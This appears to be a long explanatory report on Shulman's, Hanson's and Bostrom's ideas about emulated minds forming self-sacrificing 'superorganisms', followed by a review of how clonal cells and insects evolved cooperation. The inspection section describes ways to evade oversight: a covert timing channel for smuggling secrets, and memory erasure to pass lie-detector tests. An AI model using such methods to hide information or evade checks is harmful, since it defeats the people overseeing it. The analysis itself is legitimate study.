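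Judith can consent to testing in general terms before the clan saves her state, as Hanson's emulations do. Every copy then remembers agreeing and expects tests. That suits Hanson, who wants copies to be suspicious, but it suits Shulman's testers less well, because they learn most from a copy who suspects nothing, and the surest way to get one is to test someone who never agreed. Consent given on Sunday is also a weak justification for putting a copy through two hours of terror on what seems to be Monday, especially when the woman who consented will never remember them.

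Bradley and Saad (2025) discuss a similar conflict in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They hold that morally acceptable AI development should avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Salamon allowed that moral objections might prevent anyone from using emulations as she described. Economic competition would put pressure on such objections, because a clan that refused to run cruel tests would know less about its members than its rivals knew about theirs.

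The results also affect people who were not tested. If seven of the 10,000 copies sell the passwords, the clan will probably not use the Sunday state for its savings, and the original Judith will lose a position because of something she has never done. It would seem unfair for an employer to reject a human applicant because of what she would do if someone threatened her husband, but no employer has ever been able to find that out.

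## What a superorganism of copies would gain

Testing a saved state and resetting the copies made from it cost money and can be cruel, so a clan would do both on a large scale only if reliable copies brought it a large return. Shulman argues that they would. He defines a superorganism only by what its members will do, as a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. They needn't share thoughts, like one another or be conscious. He expects evolution to favour such groups, as it favoured ant colonies and many-celled bodies, because selection for cooperation is stronger the more a group gains from it.

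In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) discusses superorganisms in a chapter on worlds with several competing powers. He notes that fanatically devoted members would work long hours for little pay, stay out of office politics and need little supervision. In his view, members need not be copies of one person, as long as they are fully committed to one goal. Other kinds of digital mind could therefore form a superorganism, if somebody knew how to give many of them the same goal.

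Hanson argues in his reply on Overcoming Bias that property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of these gains with fewer resources than devotion would, and that emulations need such institutions anyway. Even a perfectly loyal clan has to stop other clans' copies from robbing or enslaving its members. Once courts and police exist, applying the same rules between two copies of Judith takes few resources compared with keeping a million copies devoted. He assumes that somebody enforces the rules, which is reasonable for a law firm but not for two armed states.

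### Training thousands of copies to keep one

Starting copies from a worker's best moment raises output once, by a fixed multiple. Shulman thinks teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, and using only the best as the next template, could matter more because the gains accumulate over generations.

Suppose Judith's clan trains 10,000 copies in a new branch of law for 500 hours each, at a hardware cost of $25 million. If the trained copies' output varies with a standard deviation of 5%, the best of them will be about 3.85 standard deviations above the average and produce about 19% more. The clan can copy her without knowing why she is good, because her copies will remember everything she learned, including what she learned by luck, whereas a school with one brilliant pupil can't count on the next one doing as well. If chance affects the test scores as much as real differences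 do, the top scorer will be only about 14% better than average, so the clan should retest the leading candidates before it chooses.

An extra 19% of output from a lawyer whose hardware costs $43,800 a year is worth about $8,300 a year. The clan needs about 3,000 years of her work to recover its $25 million, which takes 10,000 members under four months and 100 members 30 years. Large clans can therefore afford experiments that small ones can't. Shulman adds that some methods will work only on the person they were developed for. Rival clans will soon pick up a method that suits any brain, but one that exploits a quirk of Judith's memory helps only her copies, who can build the next improvement on it.

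This requires devotion only from the 9,999 copies who are not chosen. A self-concerned trainee might try to escape or cheat in the tests, since only one copy will become the template. But the clan could secure her cooperation by promising to retire the unchosen copies instead of deleting them. Retiring a fast copy costs about $5.30 if the economy doubles every month, so retiring all 9,999 would add about $53,000 to the $25 million. At today's growth rate it would add about $9.5 million, which would give a substantial advantage to a clan whose members were content to be deleted.

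Bostrom argues that superorganisms would gain most where the law forbids deleting or indefinitely suspending emulations without their consent. An employer would then have to support any emulations who refused for ever, even after it no longer needed their skills. If a firm needs 1,000 lawyers in a busy month and 400 in a quiet one, running the other 600 at ordinary speed through the quiet month costs $2.16 million. Running them at a thousandth of that speed costs $2,160, so the advantage depends heavily on whether a court would treat extreme slowness as suspension.

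Hanson's remedy, having a copy agree to her terms before she exists, works only if courts enforce that consent. If a trainee may change her mind after 500 hours, the contract is worth little, and a clan whose members don't change their minds keeps its advantage. If the law allows deletion without consent, employers can delete reluctant copies without a contract. Even then, Bostrom thinks a superorganism would do somewhat better, because its members wouldn't resist and it would have fewer conflicts of interest to manage.

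Bostrom partly answers Hanson's objection that no single template can be the best at every job. He suggests starting from a very versatile person and training the copies differently, so that one becomes an accountant and another an electrical engineer. He admits that the copies would have different skills but the same talents, and that the greatest diversity might require more than one template.

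### Recovering the cost, and stolen copies

After spending $25 million on training, the clan has to limit how many copies it makes for a while to keep its fees above running costs. Software companies rely on patents and copyright to prevent unlicensed copying. Shulman expects both to work badly for minds, partly for ethical reasons, since courts would have to punish people for copying themselves. Firms would also be more tempted to break the law, because they would spend a far larger share of their budgets on emulated labour than they now spend on any program.

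A superorganism could rely on its members' restraint instead, but a shared archive and contracts agreed before copying would probably achieve most of the same benefit. Hanson also suggests that the law might let patent holders claim payment for use but no longer forbid it, so judges would not have to order an unlicensed copy ended.

Contracts and loyalty do not stop thieves. Suppose a thief steals one trained state from a clan whose 1,000 members earn $55 an hour because nobody else knows their branch of shipping law. He does best by running 500 copies of it, which lowers the fee to $30. He makes $625,000 a week, and the clan's weekly surplus falls from $2.5 million to $1.25 million. If he sells the state to several competing buyers, the fee will fall towards $5 and the clan will never recover its costs.

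Hanson's book argues that low wages remove most of the profit from enslaving emulations. This is true of ordinary work, where a stolen worker earns little more than she costs to run. But a clan that restricts its numbers keeps its fees high, which makes its members worth stealing. A thief wouldn't have to break a member's loyalty. He could start her at her usual desk, with a memory of her usual breakfast, and hand her a file that seems to come from her own firm, and she would work as hard for him as she did for the clan.

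Hanson's reply therefore depends on whether computers can be made secure. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, consider this question central to the safety of emulation. They think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can essentially enforce their rights over processing time, but expect it to destabilise relations between states if computing is easy to steal. Contracts between emulations would then be hard to enforce, but a superorganism would also suffer, because its most valuable property is a file that could be stolen.

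### A first strike

Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but the retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Inhabitants who care mainly about their own survival would regard an attack as a disaster, since each would face a 90% chance of death. Shulman argues that for a superorganism, losing 90% of its members would be no worse than the everyday deletion and replacement of copies, since it could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and fill it with fresh copies. Bostrom similarly thinks that a threat to kill nine-tenths of a digital population would hardly deter it if it could immediately restore the dead from backups.

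Shulman's comparison of nuclear losses with everyday deletion leaves out the hardware. When Judith's task copy ends at eleven, the next copy can start on the same machine a minute later, but a nuclear strike destroys the machine too. If the attacker lost nine-tenths of its hardware along with the emulations running on it, the economy would have to double 3.3 times to replace it, which would take a little over three months at Hanson's monthly doubling rate and 50 years at today's rate. Spoils would shorten the wait, but a strike that destroys the enemy completely leaves few factories to seize. The comparison fits a weapon that erases minds and spares machines, such as a computer virus, much better than it fits a bomb.

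Bostrom answers that minds with unlimited lifespans, planning on a cosmic scale, might accept ruined infrastructure because they could rebuild it. That is plausible if there are only two powers, since the attacker loses a few months and wins the whole future instead of half of it. It is much less plausible with a third power that was the same size before the war, because that power would be ten times as large as the attacker afterward and would stay so if both grew at the same rate.

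The example also overstates the role of devotion. Even a selfish emulation can start again after the war if she has a saved state outside the target area. If she sees being restored as waking up after a party she can't remember, she doesn't face a 90% chance of death either. The retaliation would deter emulations who think a restored copy is somebody else and care more about themselves than about that copy. Hanson expects a population in between, who need not fear death but have good reason to fear the destruction that war brings.

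Defenders can make backups too. If one archive and a few computers survive in a mine, the first strike hasn't destroyed the defending power, and the attacker has lost most of its hardware without winning outright. Each side could then deter the other by threatening its hardware, its archives or whatever project the superorganism exists to serve. Governments would have to find out what a rival clan valued, which is harder than assuming that its members want to live. If neither side could hide an archive, each would have a reason to strike first, and two superorganisms would be more dangerous to each other than two populations afraid of dying.

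Contracts don't help with this gain, because no court can undo a successful first strike. Hanson's more general doubt still applies. He grants that coordination is especially valuable in war but asks how much of it requires shared values. Human armies already get most soldiers to act together without making them indifferent to death. The superorganism's extra advantage would be that it could carry out operations nobody is expected to survive, and its leaders wouldn't need to worry about public horror at the casualties.

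### Officials who never change

Shulman also applies the method of testing a saved mind, copying it and resetting the copies to government. A state could copy a few saved minds billions of times to staff its army, police and bureaucracy, and replace every official with a fresh copy after a short period of work, before their views could drift. He imagines as many officials as there are other residents. They could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, limits on experiments with emulated brains, or a liberal democratic constitution, but they could equally maintain what he calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Bostrom quotes the passage and adds that the immediate effect would probably be to consolidate power, possibly in fewer hands.

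Totalitarian governments have always needed officials who could desert them. Soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, a police chief sides with the opposition, or a clerk leaks files. An official who is regularly reset to the same memories is much less likely to do any of this. If she fires on a crowd on Tuesday, the state replaces her on Wednesday with a copy who never did it and has nothing to regret. The copy also can't notice that this is the tenth crowd this month unless somebody tells her. The same forgetting would also harm a liberal state, though less obviously, because a judge or inspector who starts each week from the same memories can't learn from her own bad decisions.

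Assigning one official to watch each resident constantly would take half the country's computing if they all ran at the same speed. That would ruin a state whose competitors used a few per cent for supervision, unless it had already disarmed them or brought them under the same rules. Checking each resident for one randomly chosen hour in every hundred would take about 1% and might deter most of the same offences.

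Hanson reaches part of this conclusion without assuming superorganisms. He expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among emulations because leaders can run faster than their subjects and put task copies of themselves in positions of trust. A self-centred ruler could do this if her copies didn't compete with her. Contracts wouldn't restrain her much, because a citizen can enforce a contract against the government only if the police obey the courts.

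This problem came up in *Superintelligence 18*, part of a reading group on Bostrom's book. One participant proposed that each lineage of copies should pay for its own members, have a single vote and be liable for its members' crimes. Another replied that paying for one's own copies is the default in a market economy. A critic objected that any system is feasible if one assumes a monopoly of power strong enough to enforce it, and asked where the monopoly would come from. The same question applies to Hanson's contracts, and the officials Shulman describes are one possible answer. A constitution could make these officials less dangerous by requiring that police and soldiers come from several rival clans, and that no single clan control the archive from which they are reset. The officials would be less uniform, but their ability to disagree would be useful when an order is illegal.

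### Inspectors from both sides

States sign fewer treaties than would benefit them, partly because they can't check whether the other side is complying. Bostrom lists three problems with checking nuclear disarmament: inspectors have to be paid, they might steal military or commercial secrets, and states may fear that a few weapons remain hidden. Shulman proposes an inspection team that would almost eliminate the risk of stolen secrets.

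He imagines two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies of a different superorganism. Every inspection team includes a copy from each superorganism. The team runs inside an open-source program that both states can read and that protects the inspectors from tampering. All the inspectors see the same sensory feeds, and each can independently raise an alarm that the outside world will receive. Their other messages are public and too short to hide a code. The system regularly resets the inspectors to their saved states, so they forget any secrets they have seen. A country could then let the teams go anywhere, because they could report a violation but not help an enemy plan an attack.

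A host country that wanted to cheat would probably start by tampering with the hardware. Open code guarantees little if the host owns the chips that run it or the cameras that supply the feeds. The host could show the team a staged city where everybody obeys the treaty, just as a clan stages a bribe for a copy it wants to test. The other side would have to help build the hardware, or bring its own, and choose which places to visit, without giving notice. Even then, the host might do its forbidden work on computers that the team doesn't know about. Bostrom warns that digital minds designing a weapon may leave hardly any physical trace, and that encryption could hide much of the remaining evidence.

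Inspectors could also smuggle information out through the timing of permitted messages. If an inspector may send her daily "all clear" at any of 1,024 moments, her choice of moment conveys 10 bits. Over a year she could send 3,650 bits, enough to give the positions of about a hundred missile sites to within a hundred metres. Sending every message at a fixed time closes this channel. But the alarm has to remain available at all times, and one side could raise it falsely to justify breaking the treaty. The other side would then want to show the evidence, which may contain the secrets the reset was meant to protect.

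One way of cheating that Bostrom describes would defeat the interrogation of officials. If a treaty requires each government's leaders to take a reliable lie-detector test, a leader could order her subordinates to build the weapon and hide the project even from her, then have her memory of the order erased. She would pass the test because she would sincerely believe that her country was complying. In a government of emulations the erasure is easy, since the state can replace the leader with a copy saved before she gave the order. Regular resets, which make inspectors trustworthy, would therefore make officials less useful as witnesses.

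Bostrom suggests that states commit in advance to continuously testing their key officials for any intention to evade present or future treaties. The testing would catch a leader while she still intended to cheat, but only if it began before anyone had arranged such a scheme. Emulations could also keep a sealed archive of every official's saved states, in which any missing hour would count as a violation. A government with legitimate secrets would be reluctant to store them in an archive that others might one day open.

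Hanson's contracts can supply some of what these teams need. An inspector who works for two hours and then ends must be willing to accept the job and honest while she does it, but she doesn't have to be devoted to her clan. Hanson's sealed safe, which holds two task copies and releases a single bit, is a small version of the same arrangement. But a contract between states is a treaty, and no higher court can enforce it. If a violator would gain so much that it no longer cared how the others responded, detection alone wouldn't deter it. Bostrom considers an independent agency strong enough to overcome any signatory. The signatories would design it together so that all of them could trust it. He recognises that such an agency would in effect be a singleton, his word for a world order with one decision-making body at the top.

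Shulman thinks emulations might accept this because unrestrained competition could be worse. If falling slightly behind means ruin, clans will adopt alterations that raise output even at the risk of insanity or changed values, and eventually nothing humans care about may be left. He acknowledges that superorganisms make it easier for one power with bad values to take over the world. A body that can stop others' dangerous experiments can also stop them from correcting its mistakes.

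The parties would still have to agree on how to share the benefits. Bostrom gives the example of two people who could make a dollar together but who each insist on 60 cents, so they make nothing. Digital minds may be able to commit themselves irrevocably and prove it. If so, whoever moves first can refuse in advance any deal that gives it less than 99% of the gain. The others can then accept 1% or get nothing, unless they have already committed themselves to rejecting unfair offers. A superorganism might easily make such a commitment, because its members would rather cease to exist than give way. But if two superorganisms had each committed themselves to getting 60 cents, neither could back down, and Bostrom warns that this could end in total war.

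## How clonal groups became single organisms

Shulman expects groups of emulations to develop much as ant colonies and multicellular organisms did, so it is useful to know how those evolved. In both, most ants or cells give up their own reproduction for the good of the whole. Biological evidence supports the idea that clones cooperate more readily than other relatives, but many clones hardly cooperate at all.

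### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when evolution favours helping others even though the helper has fewer offspring as a result. A gene that makes its carrier help in this way can spread if the recipients carry it more often than chance would predict. Hamilton's rule is that helping spreads when *rB* > *C*. Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and *r* is their relatedness, which is 1 for clones, a half for full siblings and 0 for strangers.

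Suppose an animal gives up raising two young of her own to guard a neighbour's nest for the season, and the neighbour raises five more young as a result. If the neighbour is her clone, *rB* is 5, well above the two young she gave up. If the neighbour is a full sibling, *rB* is 2.5 and helping only just spreads. For a half-sibling it is 1.25, so helping dies out, and for a stranger it is 0 however many young the guarding saves. Strangers do cooperate when each benefits. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of unrelated ants that start a nest together because this improves each one's chance of founding a colony.

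The rule also limits what clones should do for each other. If guarding meant having two fewer young and saved only one, a gene for guarding would die out even among clones.

Many animal societies began when grown offspring stayed at home and helped their parents. The helper then has to choose between raising her own young and raising her siblings, and the answer depends on how many males her mother mated with. If *n* males father equal shares of the brood, her average relatedness to her siblings is 1/4 + 1/(4*n*). (For ants, bees and wasps, whose males develop from unfertilised eggs, this also assumes equal numbers of brothers and sisters.)

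| Whom she raises instead of her own young | Relatedness to them | Relatedness to her own young | Number she must raise for each of her own she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones of herself | 1 | 1 | more than 1 |
| Siblings, mother mated with one male | 0.5 | 0.5 | more than 1 |
| Siblings, mother mated with two males | 0.375 | 0.5 | more than 1.33 |
| Siblings, mother mated with ten males | 0.275 | 0.5 | more than 1.82 |
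| A stranger's young | 0 | 0.5 | no number is enough |

The first two rows have the same threshold because in a clone, or in a family with one mother and one father, a helper passes on as many of her genes by raising a sibling as by raising a child. Any gain in efficiency is therefore enough to favour staying to help. West and colleagues argue that many-celled bodies and permanent insect societies have arisen only under these two conditions.

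### What counts as a new organism

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry pointed out in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995) that in several of the largest changes in the history of life, things that could once replicate independently came to replicate only as parts of something larger. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies. Their list ended with the step from primate societies to human ones, as *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* recounts.

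West and colleagues use a narrower definition and leave humans out. They say a transition in individuality has happened when members can reproduce only as part of the group and there is so little conflict within it that the group behaves as if it had a single purpose. In their assessment, groups often meet only one of these conditions, or neither.

| Group | Members depend on it to reproduce? | Little conflict inside? |
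|---|---|---|
| The cells of an animal | Yes | Yes |
| A colony of honeybees or leaf-cutter ants | Yes | Yes |
| A colony of *Melipona* stingless bees | Yes | No |
| A colony of social aphids | No | Yes |
| The fruiting body of a slime mould | No | No |
| A human society | No | No |

*Melipona* colonies fall short of being single organisms because between 5% and 14% of the bees develop into would-be queens that the colony doesn't need. Some groups behave as one organism only in certain respects. The workers and queen of the ant *Formica exsecta* cooperate when they forage or remove refuse, but they are in open conflict over how many males and females to raise.

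West and colleagues divide the process into two steps. Individuals first form a cooperative group, which may then become an integrated whole whose specialised members cannot manage alone. Hamilton's rule explains the first step fairly well, but the second is much less well understood.

Self-sacrifice is not enough to show that a group has taken the second step. Some bacteria burst and die to release substances that harm their relatives' competitors, but nobody considers a patch of these bacteria an organism. Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, compare the slime mould *Dictyostelium purpureum* with the green alga *Volvox carteri*. Both have sterile cells and the same number of cell types, but the slime mould can live for generations as separate cells and the alga cannot.

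### How bodies restrain their cells

Nearly every animal and plant starts life as one cell, so all its cells are clones. Starting from one cell also separates cheats from cooperators in each generation. This separation is easiest to see in another slime mould, *Dictyostelium discoideum*, whose amoebae live alone in the soil until food runs out. About 10,000 of them then gather and build a fruiting body. Roughly 20% die to form a stalk, and the other 80% climb it and become spores.

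A mutant that never joined the stalk would turn all its cells into spores, producing 25% more than a strain that contributes to the stalk. If spores from all the fruiting bodies mixed thoroughly before each round, and nothing else changed, the mutant would grow from one cell in a thousand to about half the population in 31 rounds, since 1.25^31 is about 1,010. If each fruiting body instead grew from a single spore, the mutant's descendants would form a group with no cells to build a stalk, and their spores would stay on the ground.

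Many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm early in the embryo's development. A mutant liver cell may then multiply, but it can't pass its mutation to offspring. Plants lack this early separation and make flowers from the same growing tips that make leaves, so it can't be essential. In *Volvox carteri*, about 2,000 small cells swim and up to 16 large ones reproduce. When a mutation disables the gene that keeps the small cells from reproducing, they swim for a while and then turn into reproductive cells, and the colony can no longer stay afloat.

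Policing is another restraint. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers find and eat most of these eggs. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons, her brothers, is 1/4, and her average relatedness to another worker's sons is 1/8 + 1/(4*n*), where *n* is the number of males the queen mated with. The two are equal when *n* is 2. A honeybee queen mates with a dozen or more, so workers do better by raising brothers and destroying nephews. West and colleagues report that policing is so efficient that workers gain little by trying to lay. Lower relatedness among honeybee workers therefore led to less conflict over who reproduces, though their ancestors had formed societies long before queens took many mates.

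Like insect colonies, mammals' bodies use policing, destroying many cells that begin to divide out of turn. But West and colleagues think policing contributed little to most transitions, because groups of clones and families with one father had hardly any competition to suppress.

Mutual dependence usually follows from specialisation. If an individual can do a task more efficiently by doing more of it, a group gains when some members do only that task, and those members may lose the ability to do others. In the higher termites, for example, queens can no longer feed their young and workers can no longer reproduce. West and colleagues say that biologists have barely studied why particular abilities disappear, and add that chance losses of little-used genes may play a part when one species lives inside another.

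### Clonal and aggregating lineages

If clonality matters, groups that form when daughter cells stay attached to their mothers should have become organisms more often than groups that form when separate cells come together. Fisher and colleagues tested this on 168 species from most of the many-celled lineages, of which 149 formed clonal groups and 19 formed groups that might be mixed. Nine of the 12 clonal lineages, but none of the five aggregating ones, had become obligately many-celled, meaning they could no longer complete their lives as single cells. If the way groups form made no difference, the chance that all nine would be clonal lineages would be about 0.9%. Their statistical analysis, which allowed for shared ancestry, also found the link significant.

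Species with clonal groups had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. Their groups also contained about a hundred times as many cells, but group size varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant.

The study has two weak points. Fisher and colleagues inferred relatedness from how groups form instead of measuring it. They also note that relatedness in an aggregating group can be as high as 0.98, the figure for wild *Dictyostelium*. *Dictyostelium* has still not made the transition, so either the last 2% matters a great deal or the amoebae have some other reason to keep living alone. Some species also fit both of the study's types. *Clonal-aggregative multicellularity tuned by salinity in a choanoflagellate* (Ros-Rocher, Reyes-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-celled relative of animals that forms groups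 by cell division and by aggregation, depending on how salty the water is.

### Breaking cooperation in the laboratory

An experiment can show that low relatedness destroys cooperation, which a comparison between species cannot. For *High Relatedness Is Necessary and Sufficient to Maintain Multicellularity in Dictyostelium* (2011), Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues started 24 lines of amoebae from one ancestor. After each round of fruiting, they mixed the spores and spread a million of them on a new plate. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023) restate the results in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*. After 31 rounds, or about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor, taking more than their share of the spores when the two were mixed. On average, 31% of the strains in a line could no longer make a fruiting body alone, and in one line 69% could not.

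All these amoebae descended from a single cell, so they shared almost every gene. But relatedness in Hamilton's rule depends on whether the helper and the helped share the genes that affect helping. Relatedness in this sense was low, because mixing meant that a new mutant's neighbours nearly always lacked its mutation.

The group also measured how often cheats arise. It grew 90 lines of amoebae for almost a thousand generations, starting each new plate from one amoeba picked at random so that selection could hardly act, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*. None of the lines lost the ability to fruit in roughly 90,000 opportunities, so the rate of loss is probably below about 1 in 30,000 per generation. From a limit like this, the researchers calculated that amoebae descended from one cell could divide for 100 generations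 or more before cheating became a problem. A human body would need only about 45 rounds of doubling to grow from one cell, and a blue whale about 57. No one has found a wild amoeba that can survive only by cheating, though the group had sampled over 2,000 strains. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues attribute this to the high relatedness of wild groups in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*.

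Losing the fruiting body might have helped the amoebae in some other way, such as by making them eat faster. Walker and colleagues tested this by evolving new lines that had no chance to form groups, and non-fruiting mutants hardly increased. The mutants' advantage therefore seems to come from something in the group stage, most likely cheating. Cheating is not always the explanation, though. In an earlier experiment, Saxer, Brock and colleagues mixed eight wild strains (*Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, 2010). One strain took over at high relatedness while three persisted at low relatedness, but cheating did not account for the difference.

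*Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) compares high and low relatedness in the bread mould *Neurospora crassa*, whose threads normally fuse with their neighbours into one colony that shares its cell nuclei. In eight lines the mould could fuse, so nuclei from different spores mixed. In another eight a mutation prevented fusion, so each colony stayed a clone. After 31 rounds the clones produced as many spores as their ancestor, while all the mixed lines produced fewer, on average a third as many. The cheats that Bastiaans and colleagues isolated grew slowly alone but did well when fused with honest strains, mainly by reducing the honest strains' output.

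Ten rounds later, seven of the eight mixed lines still held both cheats and cooperators, and in one of the lines studied closely the cheats had an advantage only while they were rare. Clonality wasn't a complete defence against cheating, since some of the unfused lines also contained strains with low yields. Bastiaans and colleagues suspect that these strains lived partly on enzymes that leaked from their neighbours.

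### Building a many-celled yeast

Other experiments instead try to turn single cells into bodies. In brewer's yeast, losing one gene, *ACE2*, is enough to start the process. Without it, a cell fails to separate from its daughters, and they form a branching cluster that biologists call snowflake yeast. When a cluster grows too large, it breaks at a link between two cells, and the cell at the broken end is the ancestor of everything in the new piece. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* describes how each new cluster passes through a single-cell stage because of the cluster's shape, so no adaptation against cheating has to evolve first.

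*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compares snowflake yeast, whose groups are clonal, with a strain whose separate cells stick together in clumps. Twenty populations of each type evolved for 24 weeks under daily selection, first for fast growth and then for fast sinking, which favours large groups. Both types improved, but the clumping yeast did so almost entirely by dividing faster as cells, while the snowflake yeast mostly became better at surviving as groups. This is close to a direct observation of selection beginning to act on the group instead of the cell, and it happened only in the snowflake yeast.

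William Ratcliff's laboratory at Georgia Tech has run a longer experiment since 2018. Every 24 hours, the researchers let the yeast settle and start the next day's population from the fastest-sinking part of the culture. The lines differ in their access to oxygen. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) reports that after 600 rounds, the clusters grown without oxygen had become about 20,000 times larger, up to about a millimetre across. Their cells had grown longer, and their branches had become so entangled that a cluster stayed in one piece even after many of its links broke.

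By Bozdag's count, the experiment has since passed 1,500 days and about 7,500 generations. Georgia Tech's *Scientists uncover key mechanism in evolution* reports that the yeast had duplicated its whole genome, which the researchers had not been looking for, and kept the extra copies. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* (2025) explains how large clusters get nutrients, which cannot diffuse far into them. As the yeast feeds, it changes the density of the liquid around it, and the resulting currents carry fresh nutrients through the cluster. *Stochastic phenotypic switching arises in response to directional selection* (2025) found that genetically identical cells of related yeast from a settling experiment produce both large clusters and very small ones, in about equal numbers.

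*Evolutionary Transitions to Multicellularity* (Ratcliff 2026), the laboratory's October 2026 review of the field in *Nature*, reports that many-celled life has evolved at least 45 times among organisms with cell nuclei, and that groups appear within 100 to 750 generations in laboratory experiments. Forming groups is evidently easier than evolving complex bodies, which Fisher and colleagues count in only five lineages (animals, fungi, plants, red algae and brown algae). The yeast is still far from having such a body, since a cell that breaks off a cluster can found a new one, whereas a skin cell that falls off dies.

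### Insect families with one father

Researchers can't watch insect societies evolve over thousands of generations in the lab, so the evidence comes from comparing living species. Hughes and three colleagues (2008) collected data on how many mates females have in 267 species of social bees, wasps and ants, then used a family tree of the species to estimate their ancestors' mating habits. In all eight lineages they tested, females mated with one male when the society first evolved. Queens with more than two effective mates appeared only later, and only in species whose workers had already lost the ability to mate and take over as queen. By then the workers could not return to living alone, so a fall in relatedness would no longer break up the colony.

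Critics objected to the inference that mating once helped make these insects social. If nearly all the ancestors of bees, wasps and ants mated once, the ancestors of the social species would have too, whatever made them social. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* notes that the same method would also show that all eight ancestors produced males from unfertilised eggs. The biologist E. O. Wilson told Scientific American that the study lacked data on the many lineages that never became social.

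Models of how mating affects helping and sterility also give conflicting results. In the simulations in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation* (Nonacs 2011), helping often spread faster when females mated with several males, because a more varied brood was more likely to include at least one helper. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* (Davies and Gardner 2018) revisits a model in which single mating had no consistent effect on sterility. After allowing for genes with intermediate effects, it concludes that single mating does promote sterility. *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera* (Boomsma 2025) objects that the rival models describe situations that have not occurred in nature.

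*Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, a study of the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, suggests how the two sides might fit together. It finds that societies could in principle evolve even if mothers mated two or three times, provided that helpers raised productivity enough. But at the measured level of productivity, helping could spread only if mothers mated once and daughters helped for enough of the early season. Single mating may therefore not be necessary, but it lowers the benefit required to a level that real wasps can reach.

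### Clones with soldiers

Some clonal groups produce members whose only role is to defend the others. In 1977 the entomologist Shigeyuki Aoki described an aphid with soldiers, young that attack intruders and never grow up to reproduce. A female aphid founds a colony without mating, and all her daughters are her clones. The colony often lives inside a gall, a hollow swelling that the plant grows around the founder. A soldier that dies keeping a predator out of the gall saves hundreds of copies of her own genes.

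A clonal group can still contain outsiders. Patrick Abbot and colleagues, in *Genetic conflict and conditional altruism in social aphid colonies* (2001), found that aphids in one American species often moved into the galls of other clones. Aphids that would fight for their own clone did not help defend these galls. They lived off the host clone and put their effort into developing and breeding.

The parasitic wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* lays an egg inside a moth's egg, and as the caterpillar grows, the wasp egg divides into more than a thousand identical embryos. Most become ordinary larvae that eat the caterpillar and leave as adult wasps. Some become soldiers, with large jaws and no reproductive organs, and die once the caterpillar is eaten. Yolanda Cruz reported such sterile defenders in a related wasp in 1981. David Giron and colleagues (2004) found that *Copidosoma* soldiers attacked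 competitors more fiercely when the competitors were less closely related to them, but not when food was short.

The soldiers may also kill their brothers. If the mother lays an unfertilised egg as well, it becomes a clone of males in the same caterpillar. A female soldier's relatedness is 1 to her clone-sisters and 1/4 to her brothers, so killing a brother benefits her genetically whenever the food he would have eaten lets, on average, more than a quarter of an extra sister survive. A few brothers can mate with all the sisters, so most brothers are expendable. Clonality removes conflict among the sisters but worsens their conflict with everyone else in the caterpillar.

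### Clones that exploit others

Cancer arises even though all of a body's cells descend from one fertilised egg. *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals* (Cagan et al., 2022) reports that cells lining the human gut gain about 47 mutations a year, compared with about 800 in mice. After 60 years, a human gut cell has about 2,800 mutations in roughly six billion letters of DNA, so it still matches the original egg at about 99.99995% of them. But a few mutations in the genes that control cell division are enough to start a lineage whose growth harms the rest of the body.

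Because of the single-cell bottleneck, children don't inherit a parent's tumour, and it normally dies with the body it overruns. One exception is a dog tumour that passes between animals when they mate. Its cells all descend from a single dog that lived thousands of years ago, and the line has lasted because a tumour that can move to a new host can survive killing the old one.

Workers of the Cape honeybee of South Africa can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females, so a worker can produce near-copies of herself without a queen. Around 1990 beekeepers moved Cape colonies north, into the range of another subspecies. The descendants of a single Cape worker began to enter the other subspecies' hives, where they laid eggs instead of working. Stephen Martin and colleagues, in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* (2002), found that the resident bees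 removed too few of these eggs to stop the invaders from multiplying. As the invaders multiply, fewer bees gather food and the hive dies, but the clone survives if some of its members reach another hive first. The bee biologist Benjamin Oldroyd called the line a "social cancer" in a 2002 article. The clone's members are almost perfectly related to one another but not closely related to their hosts, so Hamilton's rule does not predict that they would spare the hive for the hosts' sake.

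Yeast clusters have parasites too. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes a single-celled strain that evolved in the same cultures as a snowflake strain. The single cells grow faster than the clusters and survive the daily selection by attaching to them and sinking with them.

### Why most clones never became superorganisms

Clonality favours cooperation, but most clonal organisms never became superorganisms. Neighbouring bacteria are often clones, yet most bacteria live as separate cells. Nearly all aphids reproduce by cloning for at least part of the year, but Hughes lists only about 50 of the roughly 5,000 species as social, from about 17 separate origins of sociality. Marbled crayfish, an all-female species that has spread from German aquariums since the 1990s, are all copies of one animal but form no colonies. Nine-banded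 armadillos give birth to identical quadruplets, which show little sign of helping one another as adults.

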